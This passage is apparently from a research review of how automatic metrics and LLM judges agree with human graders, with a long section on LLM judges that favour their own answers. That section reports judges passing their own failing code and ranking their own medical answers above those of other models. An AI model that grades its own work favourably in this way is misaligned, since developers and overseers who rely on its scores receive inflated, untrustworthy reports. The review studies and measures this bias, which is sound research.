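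All three overlap metrics score almost as high as the judge on the solutions written by people, and higher on those written by models. But with only fifteen solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 0.64 runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so the order of the top scorers could easily change with more data. The 0.32 for sentence similarity is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.65.

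Still, 0.7 is very high for BLEU and ROUGE on single answers. One reason is that German exam solutions follow a set pattern. For each legal rule, they state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Two good solutions will cite many of the same statutes and use the same legal terms, so a solution that lacks one of these phrases has often left out a step.

Another reason is that the reviewers and the metrics relied on the same reference solution, which an expert had written for each task. The metrics compared every answer with it, and the reviewers graded with a rubric based on it. Some agreement follows from this design, as it did in the first tests of ROUGE.

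The advantage shrinks when the answers are short. The benchmark also has 531 short legal questions, each answered with a yes-or-no decision and a few sentences of reasoning. These answers have no human grades, but the LLM judge's marks can serve as a rough substitute. ROUGE's correlation with the judge was 0.69 on the 15 exam tasks and only 0.25 on the short questions. The decision is worth 40 of the 100 points on a short question, and an answer with the wrong decision can use much the same words as one with the right decision.

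The judge is only partly successful. Its marks for people's solutions were 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average, which is tolerable given that the highest and lowest of three reviewers' marks differed by 23.9 points on average. *BenGER* also tests whether the judge could replace a reviewer, by comparing how closely the judge and that reviewer each match the remaining reviewers, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passed this test against three of the five reviewers on people's solutions, but against none on the models' solutions, which are the answers developers most often want to score.

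### Being on topic and being good

An experiment on Reddit questions suggests why sentence similarity does so badly on law exams and so well on scripted conversations. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected 11,528 questions from r/AskReddit, such as what the least stressful job is. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered them in under 50 words, and the researchers scored each answer against the replies people posted.

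They then shuffled the answers, pairing each question with an answer to a different question, and scored them again. Shuffling breaks only the link between question and answer, leaving the answers' length and style unchanged. The shuffled scores therefore serve as a baseline, and only the part of a real score above it can reflect content.

Even shuffled answers can score surprisingly high. Their raw BERTScore was 84.2 out of 100, only slightly below the models' scores of 85.3 to 86.6. The gap was wider for cosine similarity, where the models scored about 29 and the shuffled answers 4.7.

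Krishnappa and colleagues asked how well each metric separates real answers from shuffled ones, which they call *validity*, and how well it separates one model from another, which they call *discriminative power*. They measured both with Cohen's $d$, which for two scores on the same question is

$$d=\frac{\text{average difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

They measured discriminative power as the largest $d$ between any two of the five models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring model wins on about 98% of questions when $d$ is 2 and about 54% when $d$ is 0.1.

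| Metric | Real against shuffled answers | Largest gap between models | Same gap after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | below 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity is very good at detecting whether an answer belongs to its question but almost useless for ranking these models. The researchers suspect this is because training the vector models pulls texts on the same subject close together, so five different answers to one question have nearly the same vectors. They didn't test this directly by comparing encoders trained in different ways.

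The same idea would explain the law exam results. Every solution to an exam task is about the same case, so a measure of topic does little to distinguish them. Many sentence encoders also cut off their input after a few hundred words, and these solutions often run to more than a thousand. In the scripted conversations, by contrast, Subasic and colleagues included random replies among the candidates as a check. Cosine similarity is good at catching those, so including them may have raised its correlation.

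*RECOM* can't show which metric agrees with people about quality, because no people rated its answers. Three LLM judges from other developers rated them on a sample of 1,000 questions. The judges easily separated real from shuffled answers, with a $d$ of 2.0 to 3.5. When they rated how well an answer reflected the views in the Reddit replies, the largest gap between any two models was 0.10 to 0.16. The data don't show whether the judges and the metrics all miss real differences or the five models are about equally good at this task.

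### Rankings that follow length

BERTScore precision ranked the Reddit models exactly in order of answer length, shortest first, although it had seemed to be the best metric for ranking them. Its ranking ran from Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 12 words, to Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 33. People's replies averaged 19 words, and a short answer is more likely to have all of its words matched in one of them.

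To control for length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one line to all the answers, predicting score from word count, and kept only the difference between each answer's actual and predicted scores. The largest gap between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09. For MoverScore the gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so it reflects some difference between the models other than length.

On long legal answers, the effect of length is reversed. *BenGER* also scores 12 systems on 581 published exam cases. Ranking the systems by METEOR gives almost the same order as ranking them from longest to shortest average answer. Only one neighbouring pair changes places, and those two systems' average lengths differ by 12 words. METEOR gives more weight to recall than to precision, and a longer answer covers more of a long reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the LLM judge ranked first, wrote fairly concise answers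 and comes sixth by METEOR, but narrowly first by ROUGE.

Length can reflect quality, since a longer exam solution may deal with more of the legal issues. When *BenGER* controlled for length on the 45 human-graded solutions, the overlap metrics' correlations weakened but didn't disappear. The length correction for the Reddit answers may also have removed some real quality, but we can't check this without human ratings.

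LLM judges have this problem too. When the three judges in *RECOM* rated how directly an answer addressed the question, the largest gap between models rose to between 0.40 and 0.57, and the models with longer answers did better. BERTScore precision and the judges therefore ranked the same models in roughly opposite orders, both apparently because of length. The annotators of the scripted conversations were told to mark wordy replies down, so a scorer that favours brevity will agree with them but might disagree with people who were given different instructions.

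### How much the answers differ in quality

A correlation depends on the mix of answers as well as on the scorer. Suppose a scorer has a correlation of $r$ with people on one set of answers. On another set, its errors are the same size, but the spread of quality is only a fraction $u$ as large. Its correlation there will be

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

The law exam solutions varied widely in quality, because their writers ranged from people working unaided to the strongest models of the time. If the quality had varied half as much, METEOR's correlation would have been 0.46 instead of 0.72. A scorer with a correlation of 0.46 on answers of similar quality could therefore be as good as METEOR.

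The scripted conversations show a related effect. On the replies where all five annotators agreed, the yes-or-no judge's correlation with the content ratings rose from 0.33 to 0.83, and ROUGE-L's rose from 0.33 to 0.68. (The judge's starting figure is slightly lower here than in the table above.) The annotators agreed most often about the random replies and the reworded versions of the writer's own turn, which are easy to tell apart. So 0.83 probably overstates how well the judge agrees with people, while 0.33 is partly a result of the annotators' disagreement with each other.

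Even a large study may reveal little about scorers when nearly all the answers are good. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained small encoders on about 539,000 texts that GPT-4.1 had rated for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They compared the encoders and two Gemini judges with human ratings of 8,617 texts in six languages. The table shows each scorer's average distance from the human rating on a scale of 1 to 5, so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the average human ratings, shows the distance for a scorer that gave every text a 5.

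| Task | Best encoder overall | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrases | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Summaries | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| All texts | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.67 |

The encoder beats both Gemini judges on everything except summaries, which looks like a strong result for small trained scorers. But the scorer that always gives a 5 beats all three on every task except paraphrases. Most of the human ratings are 4 or 5, so a generous scorer will be close to them whether or not it can tell a good text from a bad one. (The paper's text gives lower average ratings than its tables. With those, always giving a 5 would have an error of about 0.88 overall, which is worse than the encoder's but still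 better than either judge's.)

The encoder may have agreed with people more closely than the judges did mainly because it marks less harshly. That is useful if the absolute mark matters, but it is weak evidence that the encoder would rank two answers correctly. Correlations within each task would test ranking better.

The encoder probably did poorly on summaries because it was trained on GPT-4.1's ratings. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries an average of 4.24. An encoder that copied GPT-4.1's standard would score informativeness about 2.6 points too low. Since informativeness is one of four ratings, that alone would add about 0.65 to the encoder's average error.

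The differences between languages also partly reflect the mix of tasks. The encoder's error was 0.15 to 0.22 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash's in five languages, but higher in Arabic, at 0.90 against 0.76. Half of the Arabic texts were summaries, the encoder's weakest task, and its error is about what we would expect from that mix. Gemini's error in Arabic was lower than its average on either task, so it may really be better at judging Arabic.

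### Single answers and system rankings

Some of the remaining disagreement disappears when whole systems are compared instead of single answers. On the 581 legal exam cases, BERTScore's correlation with the LLM judge was only 0.37 for single solutions, but the two ranked the 12 systems almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. These correlations don't measure agreement with people, and the systems differed widely, with average marks from 36 to 62 out of 100.

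*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Judgments* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that summarise the evidence from several medical studies. Automated metrics often ranked these systems in roughly the opposite order to the human annotators.

Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its overlap score, so a system can learn the standard phrasing of a medical review and score well without working out which way the evidence points. The systems in that study predate today's models, which write more fluently and make fewer such mistakes, but the metric still has this weakness.

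### The results by task

The table shows how closely the scorers agreed with people. Figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different statistics and different mixes of answers.

| Task and study | What people judged | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (*Judging the Judges*, 2024) | Right or wrong | Large LLM judge (0.88) | Checking for the reference (0.64), exact match (0.47) |
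| Law exams (*BenGER*) | Quality, with a model solution | LLM judge (0.64 to 0.76), METEOR (0.72), BLEU (0.70), ROUGE (0.68) | Sentence similarity (0.32, on 22 solutions) |
| Scripted conversations (Subasic and colleagues) | Same content as a person's reply | Cosine similarity (0.58) | LLM judge (0.40), BERTScore (0.40), ROUGE-1 (0.34) |
| Scripted conversations (Subasic and colleagues) | Whether the reply is reasonable | None (0.17 at best) | All 12 scorers |
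| Headlines, questions, translation (Alam and colleagues) | Four ratings from 1 to 5 | Trained encoder (error of 0.61 to 0.68) | Gemini judges (0.88 to 1.15) |
| News summaries (Alam and colleagues) | Four ratings from 1 to 5 | Gemini judges (error of 0.91 to 0.95) | Trained encoder (1.09) |
| Medical reviews (Wang and colleagues) | Quality and preference | – | Many automatic metrics, some in reverse order |

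LLM judges most clearly beat other scorers at agreeing with people on whether a short answer is right. But a small encoder trained for this task can match them (BERT-as-a-Judge), and a judge without a reference may do little better than chance on questions it can't answer itself (*No Free Labels*).

When people compare a text with a reference, simpler scorers can compete with more complex ones. This task is narrower than judging quality, so a scorer that does well on it may still misjudge a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference.

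### An experiment that could settle the rest

The most important open question about the law exams is why overlap metrics agree with the graders. Good legal answers may share their wording, or the agreement may arise because the graders used the same model solution that the metrics were computed against. If the second explanation is right, the result wouldn't carry over to users who have never seen a model solution.

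An experiment could separate the two by having two experts independently write a model solution for each task. One group of graders would use the first expert's solution, and another would grade the same answers without a model solution. The metrics would score every answer against each expert's solution separately.

If the overlap metrics agree well with both groups of graders, whichever solution the metrics use, the template explanation is right. If they agree only with graders who had the same solution, the original result came mostly from the metrics and graders sharing a solution. An LLM judge should be tested on the same four combinations, because it also had the model solution in *BenGER*.

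The same design should cover a task without a template, such as giving advice, to measure how much the form of the answer matters. The candidates should include systems of similar quality, and some answers should have short and long versions with the same content. Shuffled answers and a constant mark would each provide a floor for every scorer.

A sample of 45 solutions is much too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.72 from one of 0.76. Doing so with 80% power takes about 2,000 answers per scorer if the scorers mark separate samples, and somewhat fewer if they mark the same answers.

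## Whether models favour their own answers

An LLM judge sometimes grades its own answers alongside those of other models. *Self-preference* means that it scores its own answers higher than other models' answers of equal quality. *Family bias* means that it similarly favours answers from other models made by its developer. Judges often rank their own answers first, but this alone is weak evidence of self-preference, because those answers may be the best.

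### Telling bias from quality

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing which model had written which. A judge's *win rate* is the share of competing answers it ranked below its own. Claude Opus 5 had a win rate of 99.4%, and Qwen 3.8 27B had one of 18.8%. By this measure, Opus is extremely biased towards its own answers and Qwen isn't biased at all.

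But the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers first by a wide margin and Qwen's last. An average rank of $r$ among eight answers corresponds to a win rate of $(8-r)/7$, so they gave Opus a win rate of about 86% and Qwen about 14%. Most of the gap between the two models comes from the quality of their answers, at least as the other judges ranked them. Opus and Qwen also each favoured their own answers somewhat, which the raw win rates don't show.

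To separate bias from quality, researchers need something to compare the judge's verdict with. If a program can check the answers, they can count the judge's errors. The *false-pass rate* is the share of failing answers, or failed criteria, that the judge marks as passed. Then

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

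If a judge passes 30 of 100 failed criteria in its own answers and 20 of 100 in answers by unrelated models, its ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with both groups of answers has a ratio of 1, however many failures it passes.

Most open questions have no checkable answer. For these, Ansari and colleagues hold the answer fixed and change the judge. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to an answer written by model $j$, and there are $J$ judges, then

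$$\text{Answer Rank Bias}=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k \;-\; r_j$$

If a model ranks its own answer 2nd and the outside judges rank it 3.5 on average, its Answer Rank Bias is +1.5. The answer's quality doesn't explain this difference, because every judge is ranking the same text.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculated the ratio of false-pass rates for 12 judges from five model families. The same 12 models wrote the answers. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the criteria are instructions such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, the criteria are 5,685 hidden tests for 177 programming problems, and the judge must decide whether the code passes each one. In both cases, a program checks whether each criterion is actually met.

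The criteria in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, are more subjective and no program can check them, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the true verdict. The table shows the ratios and the false-pass rates behind the LiveCodeBench figures.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
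|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
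| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are statistically significant. The counts are often small. For example, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from seven wrong passes among the 32 criteria its answers failed. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges have ratios clearly above 1.

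GPT-5 has a ratio of 20 even though its accuracy of 97% is the highest of any judge on LiveCodeBench. It made very few mistakes about other models' code, so the ratio's denominator is tiny. It wrongly judged that its own code passed 128 of the 337 tests it failed. Those errors would raise its measured pass rate on the 5,685 tests by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, 38%, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it was also much more lenient with unrelated models. The ratio measures how unevenly a judge treats different models, so the false-pass rate is the better guide to how many failing answers will pass.

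A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, with more than 200 tests in each comparison. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Both are still far above 1, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain most of the effect.

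On HealthBench, the researchers also measured how far each judge moved overall scores, after subtracting its general leniency. The two largest increases came from Gemma 3 4B, which scored itself 10.9 points out of 100 higher than the panel's verdicts implied, and GPT-5, which scored itself 4.6 points higher. Five of the 12 judges lowered their own scores, by up to 2.1 points.

Six judges have a ratio at or below 1 on HealthBench. This may be partly because the panel includes a judge from every family, which pulls the "true" verdict towards each judge's own view. When the researchers removed each judge's own family from the panel, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, but the Llama judges' ratios stayed well below 1.

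No judge is at or below 1 on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to neutral on IFEval and HealthBench, but it was 78% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. So a developer who has checked a judge on one task can't assume it will be fair on another. In the IFEval experiments with open-weight judges, self-preference was also much stronger when the judge compared two answers directly than when it checked criteria.

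### Answers to doctors' questions

The eight models in Ansari and colleagues' study are more recent, and none was neutral. The table shows the average rank each judge gave its own answers, calculated from its win rate, and the rank the outside judges gave them, with 1 being the best.

| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Outside judges' rank | Answer Rank Bias | Difference in marks (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
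| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The pooled bias was +1.22 positions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Every judge favoured its own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers rarely won.

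The last column compares marks instead of ranks, and for some judges the result is very different. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than outside judges did but still ranked them near the top, which can happen if a judge marks everyone harshly. Ansari and colleagues prefer ranks because every judge, strict or generous, has to use each place once.

The effect was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, where the eight models played the doctor and a Mistral model played the patient. Judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the pooled bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 positions at each length. The estimate was positive for all 32 combinations of judge and length, though three were too small to be statistically significant.

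Ansari and colleagues published before doctors had finished reviewing the answers, so their measure shows how far a judge disagrees with other judges, not whether it is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about three places higher than the other seven judges did. If doctors agreed with Sol, that would mean the other judges had ranked its answers too low.

However, no ranking by doctors could have shown that all eight judges ranked their own answers fairly. Any ranking of eight answers uses the places 1 to 8 once each, so the average place is 4.5. The judges gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4, which is about 1.1 places too high whatever order the doctors chose. The doctors' ranking could change only how much of that gap is due to each judge.

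The figures also suggest a strong family bias. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average mixes the judge's own answer with the one from its sibling model, but it is possible to estimate the two parts. Let $a$ be the favour a judge shows to its own answer and $s$ the favour it shows to its sibling's, both measured against judges from other families. The sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the pooled figure, so

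$$a-\tfrac{s}{7}=1.22,\qquad \tfrac{a+s}{2}=1.27$$

This gives a bias of roughly 1.4 positions towards the judge's own answer and 1.2 towards the answer from another model in the same family. A developer who swaps one of these models for the other would therefore remove little of the bias.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other, and then had each judge choose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. The bias is

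$$\beta=\rho_{\text{own}}-\rho_{\text{others}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often the judge chose its own answer in both orders, and $\rho_{\text{others}}$ is how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its bias was −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

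Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Judging ability didn't predict bias either. Given 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, 13 of the 20 models chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 noticeably favoured their own answers, four were noticeably biased against them, and three had little bias. Across all 20 models, the correlation between judging ability and $\beta$ is about 0.17.

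The direction of the bias for any one model is less certain, because the baseline doesn't fully correct for a judge's other preferences. Suppose a judge favours long answers and also writes them. It will often choose its own answer, but its preference for length won't raise the baseline, because either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one and the preference averages out. A positive $\beta$ may then reflect a preference that every judge shares. Ansari and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, since outside judges with the same preference would also rank the long answer highly.

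Another weak point is that two LLM judges decided which answers were equal in quality. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, so the agreement is reasonable, but some of the pairs the judges called equal probably weren't.

Ansari and colleagues' results show that a developer can't choose a fair judge by picking the strongest model. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and had a moderate bias, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the most biased judge, ranked fourth for quality.

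### How much self-preference is justified

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, argued that much self-preference is accurate. They used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, whose answers can be checked. Eleven models, most of them from 2024, each judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. Models that did better on a task also tended to choose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

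To see whether those choices were right, the researchers looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. They call a judge's choice of its own answer *legitimate* self-preference if that answer is correct and *harmful* self-preference if it is wrong. On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate.

A high share of legitimate choices doesn't show that a judge is fair, though. If a model is right on 96 of 100 such questions and always chooses its own answer without reading the other one, its self-preference is 96% legitimate, but it chooses the wrong answer on all of the other four.

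Qwen2.5 72B came close to this. When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Larger models generally had a higher rate of this harmful self-preference than smaller ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

### The case that judges are confused, not biased

Chen and colleagues controlled for which answer was correct, but not for how hard the question was for the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. If it guessed between the two, it would choose its own wrong answer half the time even without self-preference. The judges in *No Free Labels* had the same weakness when they had no reference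 answer.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took a question that the judge had answered wrongly and recorded the probability that it would vote for its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the opponent the same, and recorded the probability again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

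$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own wrong answer})-P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

They reran the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the old method measured. About half the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. The table lists some individual results.

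| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | $\Delta$ (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
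| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

The average reduction of 89.6% makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for some judges. It includes reductions of more than 100%, in cases such as GPT-4's, where the judge liked the other model's inferior answer more than its own. These offset the smaller reductions for judges that are still substantially biased.

The remaining effect also grows with model size, at least on the multiple-choice questions. For the five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, $\Delta$ rises from 2.8 to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. The Llama and Gemma models follow the same pattern. The larger models made few errors, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend supports Chen and colleagues' finding that strong models are especially unlikely to give up a wrong answer of their own.

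Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) posed a second challenge in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by removing writing style from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then graded their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average, by up to 1.09 points on a seven-point scale.

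Much of this self-preference was deserved, because models that favoured their own selections often received high marks from the other judges. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

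An average near zero can still hide biases in opposite directions, and when the researchers let the effect differ between judges, it varied considerably. The task is also unusual, since nobody wrote any new text. Each model did have recognisable habits of selection, and a simple program could identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. Those habits weren't enough to produce an overall bias, which suggests that self-preference depends at least partly on wording. (The next section takes up its causes.)

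### Where the sceptics and their opponents agree

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A judge that is weak on hard questions can pass its own wrong answers more often than another model's, even if it has no preference for itself. Suppose a judge treats all wrong answers to the same question alike, passing half of them when it can't solve the question and 10% when it can. Its own errors are all on questions it can't solve, so its false-pass rate for them is 50%. If another model's errors are split evenly between the two groups, the rate for those is 30%, and the ratio of the two rates is 1.67.

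This isn't self-preference under Roytburg and colleagues' definition, but a developer who uses the model to grade itself still gets an inflated score. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a correct reference answer should help a confused judge more than a judge that favours its own style.

Confusion doesn't fully explain why models favour their own answers. GPT-5 marked its own failing code as correct far more often than other models' failing code, even on tests that both had failed. Ansari and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the judge's own skill in the same way, because it compares how different judges rank the same answer. A confused judge that ranked at random would give its own answer an average rank of 4.5, but these judges gave theirs an average of 3.4.

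Some judges show self-preference on some tasks, but not all do. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than other judges did. A Llama judge gave its family 2.6 points more, and a Qwen judge gave its family 2.8 points less. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, reports no strong tendency for judges to find fewer failures in their own family's answers. Because these effects are small or absent, applying a standard correction to every judge is risky.

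### What human marks would decide

Human marks help only if researchers use them in the right place. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) includes a measure that starts with how much more often a judge prefers a related model than people do, and then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. It is positive for most pairs of judge and model. But if $J$, $C$ and $H$ are the rates at which the judge, the control judges and people prefer that model on the same comparisons, then

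$$(J-H)-(C-H)=J-C$$

The human labels cancel out, leaving another comparison between judges. This is good evidence that the judge rates a related model differently from how other judges rate it, but it doesn't show whose ratings are closer to human ratings.

Human marks would be better used to decide which answers are wrong. Experts would grade answers without knowing who wrote them, and researchers would then compare how often a judge passes its own wrong answers with how often it passes other models' wrong answers to the same questions. This would combine Pombal and colleagues' ratio with Roytburg and colleagues' control, and extend both to questions whose answers no program can check.

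Researchers need about 290 failures in each group to distinguish false-pass rates of 30% and 20% with 80% power. If a model fails 6% of criteria, experts would have to grade nearly 5,000 criteria in its answers to find that many failures, which helps explain why most studies rely on programs or other models for the verdicts.

The results could settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol really overrates its own medical answers by three places or the other judges underrate them. They could also show how much the judges' preferences overlap. Comparisons between judges leave both questions open. If every model favours the same confident, detailed style, each will rank the others' answers much as it ranks its own, and Answer Rank Bias will be close to zero even if doctors think all the judges are too generous.

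## Why self-preference arises, and what reduces it

In most of the experiments in the previous section, nobody told the judges who had written the answers, so if a judge still favoured its own, something in the text must have caused it. Researchers have concentrated on two explanations. One is that a judge can recognise its own writing. The other is that it prefers text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable.

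### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested the first explanation on news summaries, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which are all long out of date. Each model saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own, and was asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

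The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose with recognition in roughly a straight line.

When judges compared the models' summaries from before and after training, they slightly preferred the earlier ones, so better quality does not seem to justify the models' stronger preference for their own summaries. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, and these fell on the same line.

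Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Order bias could also contribute to the correlation. Before training, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 reversed 58%. A model that chooses only by position scores 0.5 on both questions once the two orders are averaged. Any training that made it rely more on the text could move both scores away from 0.5 together, even if neither affected the other.

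### Familiar wording

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model by its *perplexity*. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, based on the prompt $x$ and the words so far. For an answer with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every word a probability of one quarter. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it writes by choosing words to which it gives a high probability.

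Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgements with users' votes on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two replies. They grouped the pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written that reply itself. This suggests that self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for predictable text.

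However, the researchers couldn't include GPT-4 in this test because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of any judge in the study, agreeing with 94.5% of the votes for its own replies but only 42.5% of the votes against them.

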